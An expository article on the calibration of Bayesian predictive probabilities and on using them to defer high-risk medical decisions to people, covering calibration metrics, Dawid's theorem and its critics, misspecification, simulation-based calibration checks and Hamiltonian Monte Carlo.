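# Calibration of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimates and Its Use in Deferring High-Risk Decisions to People

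## Bayesian prediction and how calibration is measured

A probabilistic classifier takes in a case, such as a scan or a patient record, and returns a probability for each class the case might belong to. An ordinary classifier returns only a label. Probabilities help people decide how to act on the output. A doctor will respond differently to a 3% chance of a tumour than to a 40% chance, although "no tumour" is the likelier label in both cases. Probabilities also allow a system to decide the cases where its confidence is high and defer the others to a person. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argued, for example, that a diagnosis network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

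Using a classifier's probabilities to decide which cases to defer to people depends on those probabilities being right, and "right" needs a careful definition. Bayesian classifiers are attractive here because their probabilities are meant to reflect both how little data the model has learned from and how noisy the outcomes are.

### From data to a predictive probability

Bayesian prediction starts from a family of possible models, indexed by parameters $\theta$. In a neural network $\theta$ is the full set of weights. In the simplest medical problem it is a single number, the risk of illness. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ spreads probability over the possible parameter values before any data come in. The *likelihood* is the probability that a particular $\theta$ gives to the data $D$ that people then observe. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it sums to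 one. The result is the *posterior*:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th case in the data and $y_i$ is its outcome. For a new case $x$, the *predictive probability* averages the predictions of all the parameter values, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

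Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. Dayton, Schizas and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets*, describe the usual substitute, which is to draw a number of weight settings from the posterior or an approximation to it, run the new case through each resulting network, and take the unweighted average of their probabilities. Ordinary training keeps only one best-fitting $\theta$ for prediction. Simeone's *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) warns that this shortcut discards the uncertainty about $\theta$, and that results in use then tend to be worse than the model's predictions suggested.

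A small example shows how much the averaging can change. Suppose doctors have seen a certain finding in five patients and none of the five was ill. The raw frequency puts the risk for a sixth patient at 0%, which is absurd as a guide to action. Now take a uniform prior, under which every risk $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the outset. A patient is well with probability $1-\theta$, so the likelihood of five well patients is $(1-\theta)^5$, and the posterior is $6(1-\theta)^5$. The predictive probability of illness is the average of $\theta$ under that posterior:

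$$\int_0^1 \theta \cdot 6(1-\theta)^5\, d\theta = \frac{1}{7} \approx 14\%$$

The posterior is also quite wide. It leaves a 5% chance that the true risk is above 39%.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) describes an urn that reproduces this arithmetic. The urn starts with one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Over many draws, the share of red draws settles at a limit, and before the first draw that limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If red stands for ill and green for well, then after five well patients the urn holds one red ball and six green ones, so the chance that the next patient is ill is 1/7. The uniform prior therefore has the same effect on the prediction as adding two imaginary patients to the data, one ill and one well.

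The uniform prior adds two imaginary patients to only five real ones, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior. A prior equivalent to one ill patient and 99 well ones, which might suit a rare disease, gives 1/105, or just under 1%. With 500 well patients instead of five, the uniform prior gives 0.20% and the rare-disease prior 0.17%, a difference that would rarely matter. The prior therefore has the most influence when data are scarce, which is also when the raw frequency is least useful.

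### Noise and ignorance

A predictive probability of 50% can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance about which model generated the data. Enough data would remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

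The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For class probabilities $p_c$ it is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The entropy of the predictive probability splits exactly in two:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

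The aleatoric term takes the entropy of each model's own prediction and averages over the posterior. The epistemic term is the mutual information between outcome and parameters, meaning the amount that learning the right $\theta$ would tell someone about the outcome. With a finite set of models, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) notes, simple averages replace the expectations. That makes it easy to work out by hand for two equally weighted models:

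| Probability of illness from the two models | Predictive probability | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% and 70% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1% and 99% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The predictive probability alone does not distinguish these three cases. Where both models give 50%, they agree that the two outcomes are equally likely, and further training data of the same kind would not help. Where one gives 1% and the other 99%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and more data should show which. Kendall and Gal found that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs unlike the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot.

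The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the algebra implies. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features the model receives. If two patients have identical records but different outcomes, the difference looks like noise until someone adds a blood test that distinguishes them. Dawid makes a similar point about a coin toss, which someone might be able to predict if they knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air.

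Mutual information also behaves oddly as a measure of ignorance. In the row for 30% and 70%, for example, the models disagree by 40 percentage points, but the epistemic part is only 0.12 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such low scores for models with diffuse but distinct predictions as a known weakness. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds, among other objections, that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance.

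The five-patient example shows this. Before any patient arrives, the uniform prior is about as uninformative as a prior can be, yet the epistemic part of its 1 bit of entropy is only 0.28 bits. After five well patients, the total is 0.59 bits, of which the formula labels 0.50 aleatoric and 0.09 epistemic. More data can still reduce the 0.50 bits, because the aleatoric term is itself an estimate based on the current posterior. If the true risk is close to zero, data from further patients will shrink that term to almost nothing.

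### What calibration means

Is 14% the right answer for the sixth patient? The sixth patient will be ill or well, and neither outcome can confirm or refute 14%. What can test it is a large collection of such cases. If a clinic gives a 14% risk to a thousand patients, about 140 of them should turn out to be ill. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a classifier that gives a probability $\hat{p}$ of illness, with $Y=1$ standing for ill, perfect calibration means

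$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the classifier gives out. Dawid stresses that the test compares forecasts with outcomes and never with "true probabilities", so nobody has to settle whether such things exist. The condition does depend on which cases go into the collection. A classifier can be calibrated on one hospital's patients and miscalibrated on another's.

With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in more than one way. Guo and colleagues consider only the class that the network ranks highest. They call the probability of that class the network's confidence and require predictions made with confidence $p$ to be correct a fraction $p$ of the time. Simeone gives a stricter definition, *distribution calibration*, in which the whole list of class probabilities must match the frequencies. The difference can matter clinically. For example, a classifier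 might give a group of patients 70% benign, 25% infection and 5% cancer when the real proportions are 70% benign, 5% infection and 25% cancer. It would satisfy Guo and colleagues' definition but understate the cancer risk by a factor of five.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A real test set rarely contains many cases with exactly the same confidence, so people who measure calibration group similar values into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, since the classifier is right less often than its confidence implies, and points above it mean underconfidence.

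Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The results for LeNet, an older five-layer design, lay close to the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This result is now mostly outdated as a description of networks in general, since Gillis and Trappenberg report that newer architectures are often better calibrated without any correction. The diagrams also don't show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may concern only a few cases.

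The expected calibration error, or ECE, weights the bins by size and reduces the diagram to one number. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, proposed it, and Guo and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $|B_m|$ is the number that fall in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}$ is the average confidence there. Here is the calculation for an invented test set of 1,000 cases:

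| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. A gap this small can still mean many extra errors in the 90–100% bin, which holds the cases a deferral system would most likely decide without a person. The average confidence of 0.96 in that bin implies 20 errors in 500 cases, but the classifier makes 50. Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (here 0.06), for applications where the worst gap matters more than the average.

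ECE also depends on how the cases are binned. If all 1,000 cases go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.84, the accuracy is 0.799, and the ECE falls to 0.041, because slight underconfidence among the least confident predictions offsets some of the overconfidence among the rest. Simeone calls ECE a biased and inconsistent estimator for reasons like this, and small test sets add further error. One alternative that doesn't use bins is to sort the cases by predicted probability and plot the running total of the difference between predictions and outcomes. ECE is still the most common measure, and most published comparisons use it.

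### Log loss and the Brier score

Two older measures need no bins because they score each prediction against its own outcome. *Log loss*, also called negative log-likelihood, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the predicted probability of illness and the outcome, coded as 1 for ill and 0 for well. Both are averaged over the test set, and lower is better.

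They differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the sixth patient turns out to be ill, the raw frequency of 0% has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite log loss. The Bayesian answer of 1/7 has a Brier score of 0.73 and a log loss of 1.95 (in natural logarithms). If the patient is well, as is more likely, the raw frequency gets a perfect zero on both measures and the Bayesian answer does only slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.02 and a log loss of 0.15.

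Statisticians call both measures *proper scoring rules*, which means that in expectation nothing beats giving the true probability for each case. It follows that they reward more than calibration. The Brier score makes this explicit, since it splits into two terms. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) writes the split, for a prediction $g$ and outcome $Y$, as

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid g] - g)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid g)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

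The calibration term measures the squared gap between each prediction and the observed frequency of the outcome among cases given that prediction. The refinement term measures how mixed the outcomes remain among cases that receive the same prediction. It shrinks when the classifier is *sharp*, meaning it sorts cases into groups with risks near 0 or 1. Log loss splits the same way, except that its refinement term measures the remaining entropy instead of the remaining variance.

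A good overall score can therefore hide poor calibration, which is why *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) states that proper scoring rules do not measure calibration directly. Training on log loss does not guarantee calibration either. Guo and colleagues attribute their networks' overconfidence to training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss rose.

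### The forecaster who always gives the base rate

Perfectly calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Dawid imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster ignores all evidence and announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Another announces either 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If wet and dry days alternate, checking only every second day exposes the first forecaster, because those days are either all wet or all dry. However, the ordinary definition of calibration doesn't include this check.

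The same thing happens when three predictors assign risks to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. The *constant* predictor assigns every patient the base rate of 10%. The *informative* predictor assigns a 2% risk to 800 patients, of whom 16 are ill, and a 42% risk to the other 200, of whom 84 are ill. The *overconfident* predictor uses the same two groups but assigns them risks of 0.5% and 80%.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
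|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Informative | 0 | 0.064 | 0.214 |
| Overconfident | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.294 |

The Brier score and log loss distinguish the constant predictor from the informative one, but ECE does not. The overconfident predictor does slightly worse than the constant one on the Brier score and better on log loss, so the choice of score determines which of the two ranks higher.

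Suppose a doctor has time to see 200 of the 1,000 patients. The constant predictor gives every patient the same probability, so the doctor would have to choose at random and would see about 20 of the 100 who are ill. The informative predictor identifies a group of 200 that includes 84 of them. The overconfident predictor identifies the same group, because it ranks the patients in the same order. It is also easier to correct than the constant predictor. Anyone with enough held-out cases can find that only 42% of the patients it assigns an 80% probability are ill, and change the 80% to 42%, but changing the constant predictor's single probability would not separate the sick from the healthy.

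On a finite sample, a forecaster who reports the correct, varying probabilities can have a higher measured ECE than one who always reports the base rate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which the correct forecaster's measured ECE is at least one third. Varied forecasts leave fewer cases at each stated probability, so chance produces larger gaps between that probability and the observed frequency. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes the same tension more generally, with calibration becoming harder as predictions become more informative. An ECE near zero is therefore weak evidence of a good classifier unless it is reported with a measure of sharpness.

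A decision maker can act on a calibrated prediction as though it were the best possible one, according to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025). Simeone proves a version of this. Among all rules that use only the prediction, none has a higher expected benefit than the rule that treats the prediction as true. However, the guarantee holds on average over cases and is limited to the information in the prediction. For the constant predictor, treating the prediction as true means choosing the best single action for everybody.

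### From a probability to a decision

A deferral system runs each case through a set of models drawn from the posterior. The average of their outputs is the predictive probability, and the spread among them gives an uncertainty score, such as the mutual information. The system compares one or both of these numbers with a threshold to determine whether it or a person decides the case. Simeone treats deferral as one more available action with its own loss or gain, so the losses and gains of the available actions determine where the threshold should lie.

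The choice of uncertainty measure affects which cases are deferred. A rule that defers every case with a predictive probability near 50% sends the reviewer both a patient to whom two models each assign 50% and a patient to whom one assigns 1% and the other 99%. A rule based on mutual information defers only the second patient and leaves the system to decide the first. Gillis and Trappenberg observe that a decision to abstain can be no better than the uncertainty estimate behind it. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate can leave ill patients among the cases decided automatically. With a threshold at 10% risk, the informative predictor sends 200 patients to a doctor and decides the other 800 automatically, an automation rate of 80%, and 16 of those 800 are ill.

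## When Bayesian probabilities are guaranteed to be calibrated

The 14% risk for the sixth patient depends on a uniform prior that nobody has checked against real diseases. Bayesian probabilities are guaranteed to be calibrated only if the prior and the model are right. True parameter values must occur as often as the prior implies, and outcomes must follow the likelihood given those values.

### The basic guarantee

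Imagine a long series of separate problems. In each one, a true $\theta$ comes from the prior, a data set $D$ comes from the likelihood for that $\theta$, and a new outcome $Y$ then arises from the same $\theta$. The forecaster sees only $D$ and reports the predictive probability $q(D) = P(Y=1 \mid D)$. Now collect all the problems in which the forecast came to the same number $q$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid q(D)=q) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1 \mid D) \,\big|\, q(D)=q\big] = q$$

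The first step averages over the data sets that lead to $q$. The second step holds because, by definition, $P(Y=1 \mid D) = q$ for each of these data sets. The argument does not depend on sample size, so the guarantee holds for five patients as well as for five million.

We can check this probability by counting. Suppose there are 4,200 diseases, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we examine six patients for each. In about 700 of the diseases the first five patients are well, and in about 100 of those 700 the sixth is ill, which is 1/7, or about 14%.

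Credible intervals have the same guarantee. A 90% credible interval, which holds 90% of the posterior probability, contains the true value 90% of the time. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistics program Stan, explains that this is because the true parameter, given the data, is itself a draw from the posterior. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) extends this result to any quantity that depends on the parameters.

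### What the average hides

A doctor usually faces one disease with one fixed risk. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single parameter value. Among the 700 diseases with five well patients, the 14% estimate is seven times the true risk for diseases with a risk of 2%, and far too low for those with a risk of 40%. These errors cancel across all 700 diseases, but not for a clinic that treats only one of them.

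A credible interval can miss a particular true value every time. If all five patients are well, the central 95% credible interval under the uniform prior runs from 0.4% to 46%, and any ill patient among the five moves it upwards. If the true risk is 0.1%, the interval never contains it, so coverage for that disease is 0%, although average coverage over the uniform prior is exactly 95%.

This also affects how people can test a forecast. Suppose a clinic gives each of the next thousand patients with the same disease a 14% chance of falling ill and never updates that forecast. The number who fall ill will be close to a thousand times the disease's true risk. Under the clinic's own posterior, there is an 11% chance that fewer than 20 will fall ill. The 14% rate would appear only in results pooled across many different diseases.

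### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee also fails if the true risks follow a distribution other than the prior. Beta distributions make the size of the error easy to calculate. A Beta($a$,$b$) prior over risks affects predictions as if we had already seen $a$ ill patients and $b$ well ones, and the uniform prior is Beta(1,1). If $r$ of $n$ observed patients are ill, the predictive probability that the next patient is ill is $(a+r)/(a+b+n)$.

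Suppose true risks follow Beta(1,19), which has a mean of 5% and might describe a set of uncommon diseases. After five well patients, the correct estimate is 1/25, or 4%. If true risks instead follow Beta(5,5), which clusters around 50%, the correct estimate is 5/15, or 33%. The uniform prior gives 14% in both cases.

| Ill among the first five | Forecast from the uniform prior | Correct if risks follow Beta(1,19) | Correct if risks follow Beta(5,5) |
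|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 4% | 33% |
| 1 | 29% | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | 43% | 12% | 47% |
| 3 | 57% | 16% | 53% |
| 4 | 71% | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 86% | 24% | 67% |

Where risks follow Beta(1,19), the system is too cautious. If it deferred every patient whose estimated risk was above 10%, it would often send the sixth patient to a doctor needlessly, because the first five patients are well in 79% of such diseases. Under Beta(5,5), the error is dangerous because a system with a 20% threshold would decide the sixth patient's case automatically, although a third of such patients are ill. Only 6% of these diseases start with five well patients, so a small trial could easily miss the problem.

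A check of the overall average would also miss this fault, because under Beta(5,5) the forecasts from the uniform prior average 50%, which is the true frequency. Only a row-by-row comparison of forecasts with outcomes shows that the forecasts are too extreme at both ends. Even a flat prior, which may look neutral, assumes something about how often each risk occurs.

### Dawid's theorem

So far the guarantee has needed a correct prior, but Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves a result that seems to need much less. Dawid recalled in an interview with Vovk and Shafer (*A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, 2023) that the work grew out of regular meetings between statisticians and doctors about clinical decisions.

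The theorem concerns a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each evening and learns the next day whether it rained. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that all the forecasts come from one probability distribution $\Pi$ over everything that might happen, conditioned on what has happened so far. A critic picks out test days by any rule that uses only information available the evening before. Let $\bar{y}_k$ be the share of rainy days among the test days up to day $k$, and $\bar{q}_k$ the average forecast for those days. If the number of test days grows without limit, then

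$$\Pi\big(\bar{y}_k - \bar{q}_k \to 0\big) = 1$$

The proof uses each day's error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, this error has an expected value of zero given the past, so no rule can pick out days with predictable errors. If the error on the $n$-th test day is divided by $n$ and the results are added up, the variance of the sum never exceeds $\tfrac{1}{4}(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots)$, or about 0.41. A standard theorem then shows that the sum converges, which implies that the average error tends to zero.

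The critic might choose all days with a forecast near 30%, which gives ordinary calibration, or all days that follow a rainy day. The days need not be independent and the model need not be true. However, the probability of one is the forecaster's own belief, and coherence requires only that the forecaster's beliefs be consistent with each other. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and sure it will not rain on any even-numbered day. This person is coherent and therefore certain of being calibrated.

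The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who learns every outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated, but one without that feedback expects it only under further conditions. A classifier that a hospital trains once and never updates lacks that feedback.

The result of a calibration check can depend heavily on which days are tested. Dawid considers a forecaster who treats days as independent with one unknown chance of rain, starting from a uniform prior. The forecasts settle at the long-run share of rainy days, so they pass the ordinary calibration check in almost any climate. Suppose each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. Half of all days are then wet, and the forecasts approach 50%. But it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet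 day, so a check limited to those days finds an error of 30 percentage points.

Dawid himself was uneasy about the theorem. It implies that a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, a certainty few real forecasters have. Such a forecaster cannot correct the forecasts after a bad record without becoming incoherent. Dawid thought this problem was harmless for a constructed system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users treat it as provisional and will change or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. It seems right to treat a deferral system the same way, which requires monitoring its outcomes.

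### The objections of Oakes and Belot

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, answered a question of Dawid's by showing that no coherent forecaster is guaranteed to be calibrated whatever the outcomes. For any forecaster, there is a possible climate in which the weather depends on the forecasts so that, for example, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%. In a simpler example, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise.

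This does not contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster gave such a climate probability zero. It does show that calibration depends on the world in which people use a method as well as on the method itself. The construction also needs outcomes that react to the forecasts. Tumours usually don't, although treatment prompted by a forecast can have a similar effect. Forecasters can also avoid this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, credits Foster and Vohra with proving that randomized forecasts can be calibrated on any sequence, and adds that some error must remain if the possible forecasts stay a fixed distance apart.

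Mark Schervish argued in 1985 that miscalibration is also common. Every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences of outcomes, and there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable system (one that a computer program could carry out) is miscalibrated. Dawid replied that these latter sequences are still sparse, in the sense that each computable Bayesian forecaster gives the whole set of them probability zero. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) argues against that reply.

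In Belot's proof, two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. On each turn, the second player keeps choosing whichever weather the forecast makes less likely, until the average error on either the high or the low forecasts is at least 25 percentage points. The first player cannot prevent this. By a theorem of topology, the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated are therefore "meagre", or negligible, so the forecaster fails on a typical sequence. Because there are only countably many computable forecasters, a typical sequence is also one on which all of them fail.

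"Typical" in this sense has little to do with frequency. By the same standard, a typical infinite sequence of coin tosses has no limiting share of heads, even though a fair coin's share of heads converges to one half with probability one. Belot's result is a problem for the view that rationality requires people to be certain of their own calibration. It gives no reason to expect a particular classifier to fail on next year's patients, and Belot accepts that it poses no special problem for pragmatic statisticians.

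Schervish concluded instead that calibration is not a useful measure of how good forecasts are. In a passage quoted in *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, a discussion on Stan's user forum, he argues that the purpose of induction is to learn what we can from the past rather than eventually to determine what nature will do next. This view goes too far for deferral, where a threshold on a probability makes sense only if the probability roughly matches a frequency. Dawid later took a middle position in his survey of individual risk. He treats calibration as a minimal sanity check that discredits a forecaster who fails it, but concedes that there may be no forecasts that can pass every version of the check.

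### Large samples

All of these theorems about infinite sequences leave open what happens after 500 patients. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is more useful there, because it holds for a fixed truth and for almost any prior. Suppose the model is correct, has a fixed number of parameters and is smooth, different parameter values give different predictions, and the prior gives some weight to the region around the true value $\theta_0$. Then for a single parameter and large $n$,

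$$\theta \mid D \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\ \frac{1}{n I(\theta_0)}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\theta_n \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta_0,\ \frac{1}{n I(\theta_0)}\right)$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the best-fitting value and $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one observation provides about $\theta$. The first expression describes the posterior for one data set, and the second describes how the best-fitting value would vary across repeated data sets. The two distributions have the same width, so a 95% credible interval behaves like a 95% confidence interval, which is built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated data sets, whatever that value is.

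If 50 of 500 patients are ill, the uniform, Beta(1,19) and Beta(5,5) priors give predictive probabilities of 10.2%, 9.8% and 10.8%. Each posterior has a standard deviation of about 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points, so the choice of prior now matters less than the remaining uncertainty. What counts as a large sample depends on the problem. At a true risk of 0.1%, even 5,000 patients would include only about five who are ill. Neural networks violate the conditions in another way, because many different weight settings give identical predictions.

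### When the model is wrong

The theorem's most fragile assumption is that the model is correct. Under misspecification the posterior still narrows, but it narrows around the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth on average, as measured by expected log loss:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]$$

Suppose a model assumes that patients with two symptoms have twice the risk of patients with one, but both groups actually have a 10% risk and are equally common. The posterior then settles on 6.6% for one symptom and 13.2% for two. After 10,000 patients, the 95% interval for the one-symptom risk runs from about 6.2% to 7.0%, which excludes the true value. A system that defers cases above 8% risk would decide all the one-symptom cases automatically, and more data would only narrow the posterior around the wrong answer. The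 epistemic uncertainty described earlier does not reveal this error, because it measures disagreement among models in the assumed family, and here they end up agreeing.

A misspecified model can also produce a posterior that is centred correctly but has the wrong width. If a database lists every patient twice and the model treats the entries as independent, the posterior is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In large samples, its 95% intervals contain the true risk only about 83% of the time, and adding more patients does not correct this.

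### Simulation-based calibration

Even with a correct model, a computer may fail to calculate the posterior correctly. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn the basic guarantee into a test for this:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Run the algorithm on the simulated data to get, say, 100 posterior draws.
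4. Count how many of the draws lie below the true value. This count, from 0 to 100, is its rank.
5. Repeat thousands of times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the algorithm is correct, the true value and the 100 draws all come from the same posterior, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. A U-shaped histogram means the posteriors are too narrow, because the true value too often falls above or below nearly all the draws. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased to one side.

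Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated data sets for most of their examples. On a simple linear regression, a fast approximation called automatic differentiation variational inference gave strongly biased results, while a slower sampling algorithm worked well. Another approximation was only slightly biased when used to map HIV prevalence in Kenya. Talts and colleagues considered that approximation acceptable at Kenya's national prevalence of about 5.4% but inappropriate at Australia's 0.1%, where the data would contain too few positive cases.

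The procedure tests the computation but not the model, because it simulates every data set from the model. A programmer who simulates risks from the uniform prior and fits them with the same prior will get a flat histogram, but the same program will still estimate a 14% risk for real patients whose risk is 33%. Talts and colleagues state this limit and recommend separate checks against real data.

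An algorithm can also pass the original test without learning anything. If it ignores the data and returns the prior, the true value and the draws still come from the same distribution, so the ranks are flat, just as a forecaster who always announces the base rate is calibrated. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) proposes catching this failure by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood. The true value tends to fit its own data better than random draws from the prior do, so its likelihood ranks too high and the histogram tilts. *Posterior SBC* (2025) conditions the test on the data actually observed, to focus it on the analysis at hand instead of the whole prior.

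### Overconfident neural posteriors

Researchers use such checks heavily in simulation-based inference, where a scientific simulator can generate data but nobody can write down its likelihood. A common approach is to train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to return an approximate posterior for new data. The pairs come from the prior and the simulator, so the conditions of the basic guarantee hold exactly and any miscalibration must come from the approximation.

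In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested neural and older non-neural methods on seven problems, from a queueing model to gravitational waves, with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method produced overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations, but large numbers did not reliably remove it. Deep ensembles of five networks had higher interval coverage than the average single network, though some ensembles remained overconfident. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) reduced overconfidence further with a training penalty that favours cautious posteriors and, where simulations are scarce, with Bayesian neural networks.

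Newer results are better but uneven. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports nearly correct interval coverage on most of its tasks after 30,000 simulations, but clear overconfidence on one task that adds 92 coordinates of pure noise to the data. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), the intervals for a damped oscillator were slightly too narrow for all three parameters over 200 test cases. These errors matter less than those from a wrong prior in the five-patient example, but the tests were run under favourable conditions, with training and test data from the same simulator.

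*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) removes that advantage by running the rank test on held-out pairs that do not come from the faulty simulator used for training. On a simple Gaussian task, posteriors trained only on simulations failed the test, while methods that also used 1,000 pairs of the same kind as the held-out ones came close to passing. The rank test can therefore also detect a wrong model, provided that real cases with known answers are available.

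## Neural networks sampled close to the exact posterior

Bayesian probabilities can be wrong because the prior or the model is wrong, or because the posterior is computed inaccurately. Both problems are likely with neural networks, since nobody knows the right prior for hundreds of thousands of weights and every practical way of computing the posterior approximates it. If approximation causes most of the miscalibration, better algorithms and more computing power should remove it; otherwise, even an exact posterior will give poor probabilities. A few research groups have tried to find out which is true by sampling networks from the posterior as accurately as they could, using far more computing power than is ordinarily available.

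### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the possible weight settings in such a way that, in the long run, the share of samples from any region equals that region's posterior probability. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) traces the idea to classical physics. The negative log posterior, $U(\theta) = -\log p(\theta \mid D)$, acts as height, so probable weight settings lie in valleys. The current setting is a ball rolling over this landscape. One round goes as follows:

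1. Push the ball in a random direction, by drawing a momentum $r$ from a normal distribution.
2. Follow its path in many small steps. At each step the slope of $U$ changes the momentum, and the momentum moves the weights.
3. Compare the total energy, $H = U(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$, at the start and end of the path. A real ball without friction would conserve it, so any change is an error caused by the finite steps. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise keep the old ones and count them again.
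4. Record the current weights as a sample and start again with a new push.

The pushes keep the ball from settling at the bottom of a valley, roughly where ordinary training ends. The accept-or-reject step corrects errors in the simulated path, so the samples become exact if the chain runs long enough. Users discard the earliest rounds, called the burn-in, because these still depend on the starting point.

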